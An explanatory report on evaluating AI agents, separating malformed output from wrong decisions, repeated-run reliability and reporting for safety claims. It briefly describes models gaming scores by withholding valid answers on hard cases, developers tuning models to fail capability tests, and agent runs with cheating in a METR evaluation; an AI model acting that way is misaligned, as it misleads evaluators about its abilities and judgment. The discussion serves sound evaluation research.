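The sample should also include runs that passed. Kirgis and colleagues instructed their AI judges to consider only runs that the benchmark had marked as failures, which makes sense for finding unfair failures but can't reveal an undeserved pass. Mohl and colleagues found that some tasks in the easy and medium versions of CORE-Bench contained the answer in the plotting code, so an agent could pass without reproducing the result.

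Passing runs are also useful for comparison, because an error that is as common in passes as in failures probably didn't cause the failures. A fairly small sample can rule out a widespread problem. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if a reader who notices 80% of flawed runs finds none in a sample of about 75, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all runs have the flaw.

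## Reporting format and judgment scores separately

Published results should show separately how often an agent broke the required format and how often it decided wrongly, because a single percentage hides both. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), which examines how evaluators score language models on security logs, describes parsing failures that lower the reported accuracy without stopping the script or producing an error message. An evaluator can find these failures only by comparing the raw outputs with the format the parser expected, which according to the paper is not standard practice.

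### Six measures from one set of runs

Suppose agents A and B each handle the same 200 refund requests once. Agent A writes 150 valid outputs, with 120 right decisions and 30 wrong ones. In its 50 malformed outputs, readers find 28 right decisions and 12 wrong ones, and they can't tell what the agent decided in the other 10. Agent B writes 190 valid outputs, with 130 right decisions and 60 wrong ones. Nobody has read its 10 malformed outputs yet.

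| Measure | Definition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Validity rate** | Valid outputs / all runs | 150/200 = 75% | 190/200 = 95% |
| **Strict score** | Right and valid outputs / all runs | 120/200 = 60% | 130/200 = 65% |
| **Lenient score** | Right decisions in valid or malformed outputs / all runs | 148/200 = 74% | 65% to 70% |
| **Accuracy among valid outputs** | Right and valid outputs / valid outputs | 120/150 = 80% | 130/190 = 68% |
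| **Wrong-but-valid rate** | Wrong and valid outputs / all runs | 30/200 = 15% | 60/200 = 30% |
| **Unreadable rate** | Outputs with no clear decision / all runs | 10/200 = 5% | At most 5% |

The strict score equals the validity rate multiplied by the accuracy among valid outputs. For agent A, that is 75% × 80% = 60%. A's lenient score is 14 percentage points higher, so a better parser could recover up to 14% of all runs.

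The lenient score gives no credit for unreadable outputs, so it is a lower bound on how often the agent decided rightly. Counting every unreadable output as right gives an upper bound:

```
lower bound for A = (120 + 28) / 200      = 74%
upper bound for A = (120 + 28 + 10) / 200 = 79%
upper bound for B = (130 + 10) / 200      = 70%
```

Agent B has the higher strict score, but agent A made more right decisions, whatever B's malformed outputs contain. Before anyone read A's malformed outputs, its bounds would have been 60% and 85%, too wide to show which agent made more right decisions. The narrower bounds depend on reading those outputs correctly. If an extractor credited A with decisions it never made, the true figure could be below 74%.

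The simplest way to report these results is to give the five counts for each agent, which for agent A are 120, 30, 28, 12 and 10. Readers can then calculate every measure in the table and don't have to guess what a percentage refers to. For example, agent A's 30 wrong but valid outputs are 15% of its runs but 20% of its valid outputs, and either figure could appear in a paper as an "error rate".

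The evaluator also has to say which runs the total includes. Runs that failed because the payment system was down are weak evidence about the agent, so the evaluator can repeat them or list them separately. Refusals, cut-off outputs and runs with no answer should stay in the total, with their own counts. The evaluator should also report retries, because they raise the validity rate. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* allows one identical repeat request when a model returns nothing, and includes any remaining failures in its coverage counts.

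### Why accuracy among valid outputs can mislead

Accuracy among valid outputs measures judgment separately from format only if the agent decides equally well in its valid and malformed outputs. Agent A was right in 80% of its valid outputs but in only 70% of the malformed ones that people could read.

Such a gap usually arises because agents produce more malformed output on hard tasks. Suppose agent C handles 100 easy requests and 100 hard ones. It decides 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly, and breaks the format only on hard ones.

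| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right decisions** | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| **Valid outputs** | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| **Right decisions in valid outputs** | 90 of 100 | 6 of 20 | 96 of 120 (80%) |

Agent C's accuracy among valid outputs is 80%, the same as A's, but it makes the right decision only 60% of the time. If its developer fixed the format without changing any decisions, accuracy among valid outputs would fall from 80% to 60%, and C's judgment would appear to have worsened.

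Published parsing failures often follow this pattern. The table below, from *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), gives the percentage of outputs that a fixed search pattern could not parse. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and GPQA and MMLU-Pro are much harder.

| Model | ARC-Easy | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 5.2 | 32.4 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 25.2 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
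| Apertus 70B | 0.1 | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 98.7 | 83.0 | 69.9 |

The smallest EuroLLM model is an exception, with fewer failures on the harder sets, but it broke the format so often that its valid outputs are weak evidence about it. The figures compare whole benchmarks, so something other than difficulty may explain part of the difference. For example, MMLU-Pro offers more answer options than ARC-Easy. Hard questions may also lead to longer answers that reach the token limit.

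An evaluator can look for the pattern within a single test by comparing validity rates on tasks that most agents pass and tasks that most agents fail. If the rates differ, weighting the results by difficulty may help. Agent C's valid outputs are right 90% of the time on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, and averaging the two with equal weight gives the correct 60%. But weighting works only if, among tasks of similar difficulty, malformed outputs are right as often as valid ones. The evaluator can check this by reading a sample of the malformed outputs.

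### Wrong answer or missing data

Some evaluators score every malformed output as wrong, as Dropbox does when it tests a language model that rates the relevance of search results. Dropbox explains in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* that its software can't use a rating it can't read, and that broken output can make batches fail or examples drop out of the evaluation.

sysdesign-wiki's *Structured output reliability* also raises a problem of incentives in its summary of Dropbox's method. If evaluators drop malformed outputs, a model can improve its score by giving no valid answer on hard cases. If Agent B left out the closing brace in exactly the 60 outputs where its decision was wrong, its accuracy among valid outputs would rise from 68% to 100%, while its strict score would stay at 65%. A developer could produce the same effect by accident by training or selecting models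 on accuracy among valid outputs.

One argument against scoring malformed output as wrong is that a missing brace isn't evidence of a wrong decision. If the evaluator wants to measure judgment, scoring this way measures formatting skill as well. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, recommends measuring only the phenomenon of interest. On this view, a malformed output is missing data, because the agent may have made a decision that the parser didn't record.

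An evaluator can treat an output as missing without dropping it, by keeping the run in the total, reading the output if possible, and using bounds for outputs that can't be read. Agent B then gains nothing from its missing braces, because people can still read its 60 wrong decisions.

A combined score can hide whether a model's judgment improved, as Dropbox's results illustrate. Dropbox measured error as the average squared gap between the model's ratings and people's, on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 100. According to sysdesign-wiki, a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters at first returned malformed JSON in 358 of 856 responses. After Dropbox optimized the prompt, only 9 were malformed, and the error fell from 46.88 to 17.26. If each malformed response received the maximum error of 100, malformed responses accounted for about 42 of the original 46.88 points. The average error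 on readable responses would then have risen from about 9 to about 16, and the whole improvement would have come from the format. But the penalty may have been smaller, and the newly readable responses may have been for harder cases. Comparing errors on the responses that were readable both times would help show whether the model's judgment changed.

Which score to report depends on the claim. The strict score fits "This agent will handle refunds correctly in our current software", and the lenient score, with its bounds, fits "This model can apply a refund policy". Accuracy among valid outputs measures only how far the shop can trust a call that has already passed the parser, so it isn't enough on its own to support either claim.

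### Comparing formats and agents on the same tasks

Suppose an agent answers the same 100 refund questions twice, once in free text and once through the `decide_refund` tool, and the evaluator counts every correct decision that a reader can find.

| | Tool call right | Tool call wrong or unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| **Free text right** | 66 | 16 |
| **Free text wrong** | 4 | 14 |

The agent scores 82% in free text and 70% with the tool. The results differ on 20 questions, of which the agent got 16 right only in free text and 4 right only with the tool. By McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. A standard test that didn't account for the questions being the same would give about 5%.

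A bootstrap interval estimates how large the loss might be, which McNemar's test doesn't. A program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. It keeps the two answers to each question together, calculates the difference in accuracy, and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of these differences, which in this example runs from about 4 to 20 points. If some questions are variants of one another, the program should draw whole groups of variants, since otherwise the interval will probably be too narrow.

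Unreadable outputs can change the conclusion. Suppose the tool call was unreadable on 6 of the 16 questions answered correctly only in free text. If the evaluator drops those pairs, the split becomes 10 to 4, which would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Counting the six tool calls as right gives the same split, since both forms would then be right on those questions. The evidence for a loss in judgment therefore depends heavily on six unreadable outputs, and the evaluator should report the results with and without those pairs.

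*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports format and judgment scores separately in a study of what models can report about their own computation. The experiments disturb a model's internal processing, ask the model about it, and compare its reports with those from a sham condition. In most of the models, parse failures became more common as the disturbance increased. Dropping every pair with an unreadable report therefore removed more pairs because of failures under the disturbance than under the sham, so the remaining pairs were no longer a fair sample. The study also calculates the comparison with unreadable reports counted as attempts that provide no evidence. The more the failure rates differed between conditions, the more this changed a model's result.

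The evaluator should also make a paired comparison of agents A and B, because they handled the same requests. In the worst case for A, its unreadable outputs are all wrong and B's malformed outputs are all right, and A still leads by 148 right decisions to 140. That lead could come from 8 requests that only A got right and none that only B got right. If the agents were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time. The lead could also come from 40 requests that only A got right and 32 that only B got right, which would not be unusual. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the totals, so the evaluator should also publish the result for each request.

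The bounds of 74% and 79% describe only A's decisions in these 200 runs. With a 95% confidence interval around each bound, A's accuracy on similar requests could be anywhere from about 68% to 84%. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all the similar items it might have contained. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks and used a statistical model that also estimates each item's difficulty. Such estimates could help an evaluator check whether malformed outputs are more common on hard items.

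These calculations assume one attempt per task. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, so an evaluator who counted each as a separate task would overstate the evidence.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The comment period closed on March 31. In early December, the updates list from NIST's AI center still showed no final version.

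The draft's third part covers analysis and reporting. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that it recommends including confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what a benchmark can support. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results alongside aggregate results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Item-level results would allow the paired tests above, and transcripts would let others reread malformed outputs. The draft is voluntary, so it can't require anyone to report parse failures, and neither Princeton University's comment nor Smith's summary mentions a recommendation to do so.

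The other main document is *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. A post by the UK's AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), announced it in July as the network's first best-practice guidance. *Best Practice* comes closer to addressing the problem. It lists formatting errors among the failures that evaluators may find by reading transcripts, and says evaluators should categorize failure modes systematically. It also says that if an ability has several components, evaluators should measure each one separately or make sure that none of them distorts the result.

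The document also says that summary statistics are not enough on their own and that evaluators should keep full logs and report uncertainty. But it doesn't recommend publishing how many outputs failed to parse, so an evaluator could follow it, sort every format failure into its own category, and still publish only a strict score. Its scope also excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, although it says many of its practices apply to agents too.

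Published papers often disclose little about failures. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known papers on their disclosure of five kinds of information, including a breakdown of failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact figures are uncertain. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, argues that agent benchmarks should produce diagnostic results as well as an average, and lists missing statistical tests among their common flaws.

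Evaluators should also publish the raw outputs and the exact prompts where they can, because others may find faults that the counts don't reveal. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked cybersecurity benchmarks for faults at each stage, from the dataset to the final averaging. It covered 120 combinations of benchmark and possible fault, and found the fault in 34 of them. It could test for extraction faults by applying other extractors to the stored responses, but correcting the score for one formatting fault in the prompts required new responses from the models.

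## Measuring reliability over repeated runs and long tasks

One run per task can't show whether an agent would make the same decision again. A shop's refund agent will handle thousands of similar requests, some of which will take many steps. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the agent succeeds on every repeated run of a task, and how errors add up over a long task.

### Success every time and success at least once

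*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits problems where a program can pick out the successful attempt, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, but it doesn't suit refunds, because if the agent wrongly denies a customer's refund, success in other attempts wouldn't help that customer.

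If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimates for that task are:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the first formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to choose 8 runs, and only one of them avoids both failures. The estimate of pass^8 is therefore 1/45, or 2.2%, while pass@8 is 100%.

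Agarwal and colleagues conclude from ten runs of one task that eight users in a row have only a 2.2% chance of a good experience. Ten runs can't support such a precise claim. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, pass^8, the chance that eight runs all succeed, would be 0.8^8, or about 17%. With ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. The estimate is right on average, so it works for a benchmark with many tasks, but it is very noisy for a single task. In their test of a customer-support agent, pass^8 for checking refund eligibility ranged from 0.23 to 0.50, depending on the simulated customer's personality. With 16 runs each, those values correspond to 14 and 15 successes, a difference that could easily be chance.

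### Random and systematic failures

Suppose agent D always decides correctly but breaks the format in a random 10% of its runs. Agent E never breaks the format but misjudges the same 10% of tasks every time it runs them.

| | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 90% | 90% |
| **pass^8** | 0.9^8 = 43% | 90% |
| **pass@8** | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| **Average score with one retry after a malformed output** | 99% | 90% |
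| **pass^8 with that retry** | 92% | 90% |

A retry fixes most of Agent D's failures, although it looks much less reliable than Agent E. Agent E fails on predictable kinds of requests, so the shop could send those to a person if it can recognize them.

A low pass^k doesn't prove that the failures are format failures, because an agent's decisions can also change from run to run. An agent can also break the format on the same tasks every time. In their comment to NIST, researchers at Princeton University recommend reporting whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. The evaluator also needs to record whether each failure was one of format or judgment.

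*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the average score. Agent E would get a perfect ratio of 1 even though it misjudges a tenth of its tasks, so the ratio is useful only alongside the average score.

### The gap in *Humanity's First Exam*

Current models show both patterns. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting objects in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these runs to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 right answers in total. All figures in the table are percentages.

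| Model | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on whole families.

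GPT-6.2 Astra resembles agent E. If its 2.2% of wrong answers fell at random, it would answer a question correctly four times in a row about 91% of the time. It actually does so 97.5% of the time, so nearly all its errors are on questions it gets wrong every time. GPT-6 Luna is between the two patterns. It scored 61%, compared with the 31% expected if its errors were random and the 75% expected if they were fully systematic. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions a model always failed.

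Format explains little of this gap. Of the 5,823 failed runs, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% reached the output limit. Only five runs failed because of the test software, a category that includes malformed responses. A language model graded the answers and accepted equivalent wordings, so models had few chances to fail on format. The main exception is a set of 52 questions that test whether a model follows formatting instructions or other restrictions.

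When every run has to succeed, runs that end without an answer can matter even if they are rare. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues publish each model's score with and without these failures, and evaluators could do the same for malformed outputs.

The scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong. The models also had no tools and answered in a single turn, so the test can't measure how errors build up in an agent's run.

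### Compounding and retries

Suppose a task takes 50 calls, each call has a 1% chance of being malformed, and one malformed call ends the run. If the scaffold allows one retry, and the retry has the same independent 1% chance of failing, a step fails only when both attempts are malformed:

```
no retry:   0.99^50              = 60.5% of runs intact
one retry:  (1 − 0.01 × 0.01)^50 = 99.5% of runs intact
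```

The retry improves consistency even more. Eight runs in a row would all stay intact about 2% of the time without it and 96% with it.

This calculation assumes the errors are independent. If the agent writes "40 dollars" every time because it has misunderstood the `amount` field, it will repeat the mistake on the retry, and the share of intact runs will stay at about 60%. If retries fix three malformed calls in four, the share is about 88%. The evaluator should use the logs to count how many retries succeed instead of assuming independence.

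A wrong-but-valid call triggers no retry, because the parser accepts it. Suppose each call also has a 1% chance of being valid but wrong, and one such call ruins the run. Without retries, about 36% of runs succeed, and half of the failures are due to format. With one retry per call, about 60% succeed, and nearly all the remaining failures come from wrong decisions. Retries can therefore keep most of an agent's format errors from affecting its score, while its judgment errors still lower it.

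Errors may cluster, so the evaluator should compare the observed share of runs with no malformed calls with the share predicted if errors were independent. If 1% of calls are malformed, the predicted share for 50-call runs is about 61%. An observed share of 85% would mean that the errors are concentrated in a few runs. Reading those runs may reveal a particular tool or field that causes the errors.

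### What the Princeton study measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Does the agent get the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost? | Five runs of each task |
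| **Robustness** | Does accuracy hold up when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data and tool formats, and five rewordings of each instruction |
| **Predictability** | Does the agent's confidence match its success? | The agent rates its confidence after each task |
| **Safety** | How often does the agent break rules, and how serious is the harm? | A language model reads the transcripts |

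They tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero. They acknowledge that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximize accuracy.

In the combined results from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Agents coped well with tool faults (0.81 to 1.00) and changed formats (0.82 to 1.00), but rewording the instructions caused larger losses for many of them (0.76 to 0.96). Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026,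 so this conclusion may not hold for newer models.

Outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated runs end the same way, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scored 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14, because failing every time counts as consistent. The consistency scores of 30% to 75% in an earlier post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, are out of date because the original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results.

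These measures can't separate format noise from unstable judgment. If the refund agent passes four runs out of five, its consistency on that task is 0.36 whether the fifth call lacked a brace or denied the refund. The model that rates the severity of errors can label an error a "parse error", but none of the twelve metrics reports that label. Rabanser and colleagues list a better classification of failures as future work, including distinguishing errors that a retry can correct from persistent ones.

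Their test of changed formats comes closest to separating format failures from judgment failures. For the airline tasks, they renamed fields such as `flight_number` to `flightNumber`, changed "14:00" to "2:00 PM" and wrapped the tool's reply in another object. If accuracy falls, the agent may have misread the reply or written a malformed call, and the score doesn't show which. The score is also a ratio of two accuracies, capped at 1, so an agent that fails ten tasks it had passed and passes ten it had failed appears perfectly robust. Comparing the results task by task would reveal these changes.

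### Changing the format on purpose

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) asked four models the same questions in five required output formats, including plain text, JSON and text between markers. Each model answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times in each format. Mehta calculated the gap between the best and worst formats in accuracy and in the share of outputs that the extractor could read.

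| Model | Gap in accuracy (points) | Gap in readable outputs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Most of the change in accuracy came from format failures. When the prompt asked for JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its outputs with a code fence. The extractor could read only 2.8% of its JSON outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. Unreadable outputs counted as wrong, so the gap in strict accuracy doesn't show how much the format changed the model's decisions. To measure that, an evaluator would calculate the gap from lenient scores.

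Two features of the test may exaggerate the gaps. It limited outputs to 24 tokens, even though one format asked for reasoning before the answer, so some unreadable outputs may have been cut off. The best and worst of five scores will also differ by chance even if the format has no effect, so a gap as small as Qwen's could be mostly noise.

The extractor can also make a model seem more sensitive to prompts than it is. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) cites a finding by Hua and colleagues that simple extraction rules cause much of the reported sensitivity to prompts, and that rankings agree better when a language model judges the answers. It also cites evidence that rewording a user's request makes tool calls match the reference less often, largely because the parameter values differ. Such calls can be well-formed but wrong, so a better extractor wouldn't fix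 them.

### Splitting the variation into its parts

An evaluator can combine repeated runs with changes of format:

1. Choose k to suit the claim, and run each task well over k times with the deployed system's settings. Reasoning effort matters as much as temperature. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's family score in *Humanity's First Exam* fell from 92.4% to 74.3%.
2. Repeat the runs in two or three output formats. Keep the task, the information the agent reads, the permitted decisions and the room for reasoning the same.
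3. For every run, record whether the output was valid, which decision a reader finds in it, and the grader's verdict.
4. Have the grader score the same stored outputs several times, since rerunning the whole test, as in the LiveMCPBench audit, mixes the grader's variation with the agent's.

The following invented results are for 100 tasks with ten runs each, in one format and with an accurate grader.

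| Tasks | Pattern over ten runs | Strict pass^8 | Lenient pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Right and valid every time | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | Right every time, malformed once | 20% | 100% |
| 6 | Valid every time, right eight times | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 4 | Valid every time, never right | 0% | 0% |
| **All 100** | | **82.1%** | **90.1%** |

The agent's strict pass^8 is 17.9 points below a perfect score. Format failures account for 8.0 of those points, unstable decisions for 5.9, and decisions that are wrong every time for 4.0. Most of the format problem would not show up in the average scores, because format failures lower the average by only one point, from 94.8% under lenient scoring to 93.8% under strict scoring.

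The runs in other formats show whether the format changes the agent's decisions. If the agent approves a valid refund in all ten runs with one format but in only two of ten with another, the format probably affected its judgment. A difference of ten to nine is only weak evidence of an effect. To estimate how much results vary by chance, the evaluator can run two batches in the same format and compare them.

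Grader errors compound over repeated runs, as agent errors do. A grader that wrongly fails a random 1% of correct runs would give a perfect agent a pass^8 of about 92%. Repeated grading won't reveal an error that the grader makes every time, so people still need to check a sample of its verdicts.

An evaluator computing a bootstrap interval should keep all the runs of a task together when resampling. Extra runs make the estimate for each task more precise, but they can't replace a larger set of tasks. Most family scores in *Humanity's First Exam* have margins of 4 to 8 points either way, even with 136 families and 24 runs in each.

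## What each kind of failure means for a safety claim

Evaluators often run these tests to support one of four claims: that a model can't do something dangerous, that it doesn't choose to do harm, that a deployed system is dependable, or that an automated safety check works. Format failures and judgment failures affect each claim differently.

| Claim | What a malformed output means | What a wrong-but-valid output means |
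|---|---|---|
| **The model can't do something dangerous** | It may hide a success | Evidence of inability, if the evaluator gave the model a fair chance |
| **The model doesn't choose to do harm** | Evidence of any choice a reader can find in it | Evidence of the choice it states |
| **The deployed system is dependable** | A failure that usually stops the action | A failure that the system carries out |
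| **An automated check works** | No verdict, so the system's default decides | A missed harm or a false alarm |

### Inability and spurious failures

When an evaluator tests for a dangerous ability, a low score is the reassuring result. Any failure that has nothing to do with ability therefore makes the model look safer than it is. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines that sort failures into three groups:

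- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. METR's examples include not following simple formatting, refusing on ethical grounds, bugs in the scaffold and errors in automatic scoring.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix. The model might reason incorrectly about a difficult technical concept, for instance.
- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may cause problems on other tasks. One example is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

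The evaluator improves the agent on development tasks, then runs it on separate test tasks. If a spurious failure appears in the test, the evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the error and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures in the test still count as failures.

METR gives some criteria for deciding whether a model's bad habit is spurious. An attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct it, and it should recur, mostly in the same direction. A refund agent that keeps leaving out the closing brace meets these criteria, but not one that gets amounts wrong, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

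The reason for this leniency is that a format failure may not protect anyone. Someone who steals or downloads a model can train it to write valid calls, and users of a public model can try many prompts. METR also wanted to make it harder for a developer to pass by adjusting a model to fail the specific test tasks. But METR had not yet confirmed by experiment that the three groups behave as described, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

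METR's *Resources* warns that treating real failures as spurious overestimates a model's ability, while overlooking failures that are easy to fix underestimates it. An overestimate is the safer error for a claim that a model can't do something, because it only makes the claim harder to support. However, it might lead a developer to restrict a model to prevent something it can't do.

In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini and found that they did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on their capabilities. METR classed about 70% of the failures it observed as spurious, and a few days of work on the agent improved performance substantially. However, METR defined "spurious" broadly, and with earlier models a small effort had fixed only about half of such failures.

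### From 100 runs to an upper limit

Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous task 100 times in a safe test environment. It succeeds in 20 runs, produces malformed output in 30, and makes real errors in 50. The strict score is 20%, but that isn't an upper limit on the model's success rate, because all 30 malformed runs might have succeeded with correct formatting. The results support only the claim that the model succeeds at most 50% of the time in this test.

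Leaving out the malformed runs gives 20 successes in 70, or 29%, which isn't an upper limit either.

Reading the malformed outputs can narrow the range if they contain the whole answer. In a long task, though, a malformed call at step 3 may end the run before the agent has produced anything to judge, so the evaluator has to correct the call and let the run continue.

The 50% limit also applies only to these 100 runs. A 95% confidence interval around 50 out of 100 extends to about 60%. In an example protocol, METR therefore requires the whole interval to lie below the danger threshold. If it doesn't, the evaluator either reruns all the tasks, correcting for the repeated checks, or treats the model as above the threshold. With a threshold of 55%, this agent would not pass yet.

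The limit also depends on the 50 real errors remaining errors. Better tools or a larger token budget might turn some of them into successes, so anyone making the claim has to state the scaffold and resource limits the evaluator used.

### Reporting inability in 2025 and 2026

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) tested models as research agents in two simple scaffolds. Malformed responses affected 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, 6.2% of GPT-4o's and 0.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Many of the affected runs may have recovered, but a low score for GPT-OSS-120B is still weaker evidence of inability than the same score for Sonnet. According to the paper, its results bound what the models achieve in minimal scaffolds, which may be less than they could do in better ones.

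*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) had a similar problem. Its researchers replaced GPT-5.3 Codex with Claude Opus 4.8 after a pilot run because the first model couldn't use their scaffold effectively. Even after several rounds of improvement, two-thirds of survey respondents said the scaffold's limitations might explain a failed run.

How evaluators score one kind of run can decide the result. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol estimated the model's task horizon, the length of task it can handle, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to a July 2026 eWeek article, the estimate was 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours, beyond the range where METR considers the test reliable, if they counted as successes. Like a malformed run, a run with cheating doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task properly,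 so the lower figure can't serve as an upper limit on the model's ability.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, and several would help a reader judge whether format failures lowered a score. Reports should describe:

- the required answer format and any scoring details that could change the result
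- the prompts, tools, scaffold and token limits
- the safeguards active during the test and, where relevant, how many items the model refused
- the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether the evaluator chose them before the test

In one of the standard's invented examples, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. In another, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions but scores 63.7% with more scaffolding, larger limits and the best of five attempts. If both examples described the same test, whether the model scored below 60% would depend on how much the evaluator did to raise its score.

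McCaslin and colleagues note that overly rigid grading, such as rejecting an answer in different units, can lower a capable model's score. Their model report text describes reviewing transcripts for spurious failures before the main test. But their summary checklist doesn't ask for the number of malformed outputs, so a developer could complete it and still leave readers unable to calculate an upper limit like the 50% above. The standard also covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can fully comply.

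McCaslin and colleagues cite two examples from OpenAI's model reports that show why such details matter. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. A harder test is good for detecting strong ability, but a low score on it is weaker evidence of inability. In another report, a model with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them. Removing a model's refusals can therefore damage its performance, so testing only the version without safeguards may also underestimate what the model can do.

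### Whether a model chooses to do harm

To support a claim about an agent's choices, the evaluator needs to know what the agent tried to do. If a man asks the refund agent for the refund on order A17, which belongs to someone else, the agent should refuse. A grader that checks only whether money moved will misgrade some outcomes.

| Agent's output | Verdict if the grader checks only the payment | What the evaluator should record |
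|---|---|---|
| **Valid call that sends the money** | Unsafe | Harmful choice |
| **The same call without its closing brace** | Safe | Harmful choice and format failure |
| **"I can't refund someone else's order", with no call** | Safe | Refusal |
| **The same refusal, with a call that sends the money** | Unsafe | Harmful choice, with a refusal in the text |
| **Garbled text with no clear decision** | Safe | Undetermined |

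The malformed call is evidence that the agent made a harmful choice, even though nobody lost money. If the agent were slightly better at formatting, the payment would have gone through.

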